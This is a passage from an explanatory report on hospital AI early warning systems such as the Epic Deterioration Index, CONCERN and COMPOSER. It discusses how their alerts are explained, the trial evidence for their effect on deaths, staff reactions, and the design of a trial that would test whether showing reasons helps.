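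The 12 systems use between 4 and 111 inputs each, and 226 different ones in total. The only inputs common to all the systems except CONCERN, which relies on nurses' records, are systolic pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and temperature. So two hospitals could give different reasons for an alert about the same patient just because one hospital's model doesn't include the measurement that matters. Four of the systems also use treatments such as intravenous fluids as inputs, which can mislead readers in the same way as the ventilator's tidal volume.

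### The Epic Deterioration Index

Epic sells electronic health record software, and its Deterioration Index is the most frequently used automated early warning system, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. The index uses 31 measures to calculate a score out of 100, which is updated every 15 minutes and shown to staff with a colour. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) gives the bands as green below 30, yellow from 30 to 59 and red above 60.

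The model is an ordinal logistic regression, a type of logistic regression for outcomes that have an order of severity. For any one level of severity, it has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

where $p$ is the risk, $\alpha$ is a constant, $x_j$ is an input and $\beta_j$ is its weight. The left side is called the log-odds. Because the right side is a sum, Epic could in principle give staff an exact list of reasons, much like the points column of NEWS. As with any linear model, single-patient permutation and marginal SHAP would agree on the list.

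The list is exact only on the log-odds scale, which few nurses use. Suppose a patient's log-odds would be −3 with normal readings, a risk of 4.7%. Fast breathing and low oxygen each add 1.5, which brings the risk to 50%. Whichever is added first raises the risk by 13 percentage points, and the other raises it by 32. Single-patient permutation assigns 32 points to each, a total of 64, although the risk rose by only 45. SHAP assigns about 23 to each. A hospital that wants to show contributions to the risk itself therefore has to choose between methods, even with this fairly simple model.

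Some staff who have used the index find it opaque. *Clinical Implementation of an AI Early Warning System Algorithm* (Meehan, Core and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, where nurses had to tell a doctor or another prescriber about every new red score. In a survey afterwards, 59% of 44 nurses and 19% of 47 prescribers said the score had not helped with patient care. Staff complained that they did not know how the software calculated the score, that chronic illness kept some scores high, and that some patients who were visibly getting worse had low scores.

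A list of reasons would have addressed the first complaint but not the third. It might also have addressed the second, because a nurse who saw age and an old diagnosis at the top of the list could discount the score. Most red scores were also false alerts. A score above 60 identified 59.8% of the patients who had an adverse event, but only 17.6% of the patients with such a score went on to have one.

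Published counts of each system's inputs differ. Van der Vegt and colleagues list 15 for the Epic index and 57 for eCARTv5, compared with 31 and 97 in other counts. For eCARTv5, they probably counted each measurement once, while its developers counted the latest value, the lowest value and the trend separately. The Epic counts may differ for the same reason. The lower counts are closer to the number of entries a nurse would want on a list.

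### eCART, CONCERN and COMPOSER

The eCARTv5 software calculates a new score whenever staff record an observation. The ranking that Churpek and colleagues published covers the whole model, so explaining a single alert requires another method, such as SHAP.

Any such list could include old results. When a measurement is missing, the software uses the patient's most recent value. It stops reusing blood gas and lactate results after 24 hours, because doctors tend to order those tests only for patients who are already deteriorating, but Churpek and colleagues give no time limit for other results. A potassium level from Monday could therefore be among the reasons for an alert on Thursday.

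CONCERN puts its coloured score on the patient list that nurses, doctors and other prescribers see when they log in. Double-clicking the score opens a screen that shows the factors behind it, a trend line of up to 72 hours, and a scale that compares the patient with others in the hospital (Rossetti and colleagues, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, 2025). Clicking on a factor opens the records behind it.

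The software updates the score every hour from the past 24 hours of records. One sign of a nurse's concern is measuring vital signs every two hours when ward policy is every six. Another is withholding a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because a patient's pulse is near 60 instead of the usual 90 or so.

Each factor on the screen combines several inputs. For instance, the frequency of vital signs is one factor that covers the measurement pattern for every vital sign. Grouping inputs this way largely avoids splitting credit among correlated ones. Rossetti and colleagues call their approach explainable, but they describe the display without giving a formula for deciding which factors determined a score. The choice of formula matters more because the score combines several models.

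COMPOSER is a neural network that predicts sepsis in the emergency departments of UC San Diego Health in California. Nurses get an alert listing the inputs that contributed most to the prediction. The software can also withhold a prediction when a patient's data differ too much from the training data. This addresses extrapolation in the prediction, but not in a method that explains the prediction by scrambling inputs.

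The published descriptions of these four systems don't name permutation importance as the source of any list that staff see. The method's weaknesses matter for hospitals that build their own displays and for anyone who uses it to check a model, but there is no documented case of ward nurses relying on it.

Regulators don't require a ranked list either. In the United States, software that advises clinicians is exempt from medical device regulation only if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice. Under the Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, developers who want the exemption should explain the data, logic and testing behind the advice in plain language. Alerts that call for immediate action generally don't qualify, because staff have no time for such a review. Developers can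 instead seek the agency's clearance, as eCARTv5's did. The European Union's AI Act classes AI in many medical devices as high-risk. It requires instructions for hospitals on a system's accuracy, its limits and how to interpret its output, plus information that helps explain the output "where applicable". Staff who oversee the system must also be able to recognise the risk of overreliance. These duties do not apply to medical devices yet.

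### The CONCERN trial

CONCERN has the strongest evidence of any of these systems. Rossetti and colleagues randomly assigned hospital units to use it or continue usual care. The trial covered 74 units in two health systems and about 60,000 admissions, according to a summary in NEJM Journal Watch. In the units with CONCERN, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death for every 250 patients.

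Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports relative reductions of 35.6% in risk of death, 11.2% in length of stay and 7.5% in risk of sepsis. The raw death rates differ by 42%, so the 35.6% figure was presumably adjusted for differences between the two groups of patients.

This is an unusually good result. Only one of the ten randomised trials in the 2023 review of displays found a significant effect on its main outcome.

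The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists fewer unplanned transfers to intensive care among its aims, but these transfers became more common. This increase may partly explain why fewer patients died, since patients who reach intensive care early have a better chance of surviving. In a commentary on the trial, Liu recommends that hospitals add intensive care capacity before they adopt such a system.

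The original plan was to compare units, but many patients moved between units during their stay, so the researchers compared individual patients instead. Some patients in the usual-care group may have spent time on a unit with CONCERN, which would probably make the measured benefit smaller than the real one. The researchers had also expected nurses to chart differently once they knew the software was using their records, and had planned to update the model every three months, but after an interim check they kept the same version throughout.

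The trial can't show how much the list of factors contributed. Everyone on the unit saw the colour, but only people who double-clicked saw the factors. The units also got training sessions, pocket cards, posters and local champions. The colour alone could explain the benefit. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* points out that other staff rarely read nurses' comments in electronic records, and that paper charts made it easier to flag a concern, for example by clipping a coloured sheet to the front. Rossetti gives a similar account in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* and credits the system with "making nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team", which the colour does even without the list.

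### Epic alerts that call a team automatically

Nahass, Hanna and colleagues (2026) studied the Epic index at 11 New Jersey hospitals in a paper in *NEJM AI*. When a patient's score reached the red band, the software notified the hospital's rapid response team, which brings critical care skills to the bedside. According to Pennic, the message went directly to the team's mobile devices.

RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, reports that the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients. After the hospitals introduced the system, the death rate in this group fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

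The fall in deaths is large, but the study compared patients before and after the change, so anything else that improved in those years could have contributed. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjustment for how sick the patients were, so part of the raw difference came from the mix of patients. If staff measured vital signs more often once alerts depended on them, more patients with a brief abnormality would have counted as high-risk, which would have lowered the group's death rate even if care had not improved.

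The automatic call also limited how much an explanation could matter, because it summoned the rapid response team whether or not the nurse had read any reasons for the alert. A list of reasons might still have helped the team decide what to examine first, but the study did not test this. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". RWJBarnabas Health attributes it to the combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the health record and automatic calls.

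The Yale comparison supports O'Mahony's view. Edelson and colleagues found that the Epic index was among the least accurate of the six scores they tested. About 81% of the time, it ranked a stay with a deterioration above one without, compared with 83% for NEWS and 90% for eCARTv5. If an index that is less accurate than a paper score can help save lives, a quick response to the alert probably accounts for much of the benefit.

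### Patients just above and just below the threshold

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, a study of the Epic index at Stanford University Hospital, uses regression discontinuity, a stronger design than a before-and-after comparison. Staff got an alert when a patient's score reached 65. A patient whose score peaks at 66 is probably about as sick as one whose score peaks at 64, but only the first sets off an alert. If patients just above the threshold do better than patients just below it, the alert is the most likely reason.

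*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) reports a study of 9,938 patients in which alerts were associated with a reduction of 10.4 percentage points in the share of patients who had at least one of three outcomes: a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The estimate applies to patients with scores near the alert threshold, so it doesn't show what the alert does for someone with a score of 90.

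Stanford counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome because the aim was to help patients before they needed one. In New Jersey, more of these calls were part of how the system was supposed to work, and both views make sense. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* explains that the Stanford alert started an agreed workflow between the ward's own nurses and doctors, who could often deal with the problem themselves. The same alert could therefore look like a success in one study and a failure in the other, depending on who responds to it.

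The evidence for COMPOSER is a before-and-after comparison of 6,217 patients with sepsis in two emergency departments. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) found that the death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend, a relative reduction of 17%. COMPOSER's alert lists its main inputs, but the hospitals introduced the list and the alert together, so the study can't separate their effects.

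### What staff did with the alerts

An alert can help a patient only if it changes what somebody does, and clinicians often report that it did not. *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System Designed to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of staff at a Philadelphia hospital about 362 live alerts. Responses came from 180 nurses and 107 providers (doctors and others who can prescribe). Only 30% of the nurses and 9% of the providers said the alert had changed how they managed the patient.

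These are self-reports from people who chose to answer, but they concern real patients and recent alerts, unlike answers in vignette experiments. In the Mayo pilot, by contrast, nurses were less positive than prescribers. This may be because Mayo nurses already had a simpler score, which they preferred, and had to make a call for every new red score.

Junior doctors had similar doubts in a more recent survey, *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*. Of 80 trainees, 42 found neither their hospital's sepsis alert nor the advisor tool that went with it helpful. Among the 67 who found at least one of them unhelpful, 74.6% said the tools often fired for patients who clearly didn't have sepsis, and 68.7% said the alert was redundant because patients with sepsis already had the right orders. Showing the reasons for an alert might help a doctor dismiss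 a false alarm faster, but it would make no difference when the alert is redundant, because the doctor already knows the patient has sepsis.

Doctors also respond to information that isn't available to the model. *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients* (Jang, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) studied 830 ward patients at a Korean hospital whose scores triggered a text message to the doctor and the nurses' station. Doctors took action for 58.9% of them, through a specialist consultation, a move to intensive care, or a formal decision not to use life-sustaining treatment. They only observed the rest.

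The death rate was much higher in the group where doctors acted. The paper's abstract gives the rates as 34.8% and 9.7%, but its results give 38.2% and 1.8%, and both pairs are possible with these group sizes. Doctors acted for the sickest patients, and some of the actions were decisions to let a patient die without intensive care, so the figures don't mean that acting was harmful. Jang and colleagues think the doctors were weighing frailty, dementia and whether the patient could walk. The model uses none of these, so a list of reasons drawn only from its inputs would leave them out.

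### A trial of the reasons alone

To find out whether reasons help, researchers would have to keep the model, the threshold, the people who get the message, the rules for responding and everything else about the alert the same. The software would work out the reasons for every alert but show them for only some patients. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York has done something similar with whole alerts. Its *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients in which the software created alerts for both groups but sent them for only one. That study was not randomised, but hiding the reasons at random is technically no harder.

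Comparing two versions of the alert would not be enough, because a list such as "breathing rate 24, oxygen saturation 91%" gives the nurse two readings as well as a ranking, and the readings might be the useful part. A third version could separate the effect of the readings from that of the ranking.

| Version | What staff see |
|---|---|
| Score only | The risk score and the patient's name |
| Score and readings | The same, plus recent vital signs and laboratory results in a fixed order |
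| Score, readings and reasons | The same, plus the model's three main reasons |

The difference between the last two versions is the effect of the explanation. If the readings alone did as well, a hospital could leave out the list and avoid its problems with correlated inputs.

Randomising patients would be simplest, with every alert about a patient in the same format even after the patient changes wards. But nurses would see all three versions. A nurse who has learned from the lists that the model reacts strongly to oxygen may check oxygen first even when the list is hidden, which would shrink the measured difference between formats. Randomising wards avoids this, but it needs more alerts and has the same problem as the CONCERN trial with patients who move.

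The choice of outcome decides how large the trial must be. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares with the outcome. Suppose reasons lowered deaths among high-risk patients from the 18.6% in New Jersey to 17.6%. Detecting that would take about 23,000 patients per version, so a comparison of just two versions would need twice as many patients as the New Jersey study. If the outcome were whether a nurse reached the bedside within 30 minutes, and reasons raised this from 50% to 55%, about 1,560 patients per version would be enough.

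Randomising wards instead of individual patients would raise these numbers, because patients on the same ward tend to get similar care. The multiplier is $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of patients per ward and $\rho$ measures how similar they are. With 100 patients per ward and a $\rho$ of 0.02, the multiplier is about 3, so 1,560 becomes roughly 4,650.

A realistic trial would therefore measure what staff do and monitor deaths only for safety. Speed alone would be a poor outcome, since a list that made nurses respond quickly to every false alert would look like a success. Researchers could record what the nurse does first, as with simulated alerts, along with whether the patient turned out to need help and how long a false alert kept the nurse from other patients. They would also need to log who opened the list, because if it were two clicks away, as in CONCERN, a finding of no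 effect might only mean that nobody looked at it.

Such a trial could also measure the harm from misleading rankings without deliberately misleading anyone. The software saves the hidden lists too, so researchers could later sort the alerts into two sets by whether grouping correlated measurements would have changed the top reason. Within each set, chance would have decided which lists staff saw. If seeing the list delayed staff in finding a patient's low blood pressure only where splitting credit among correlated measurements had moved blood pressure down the list, the ranking would be the likely cause.
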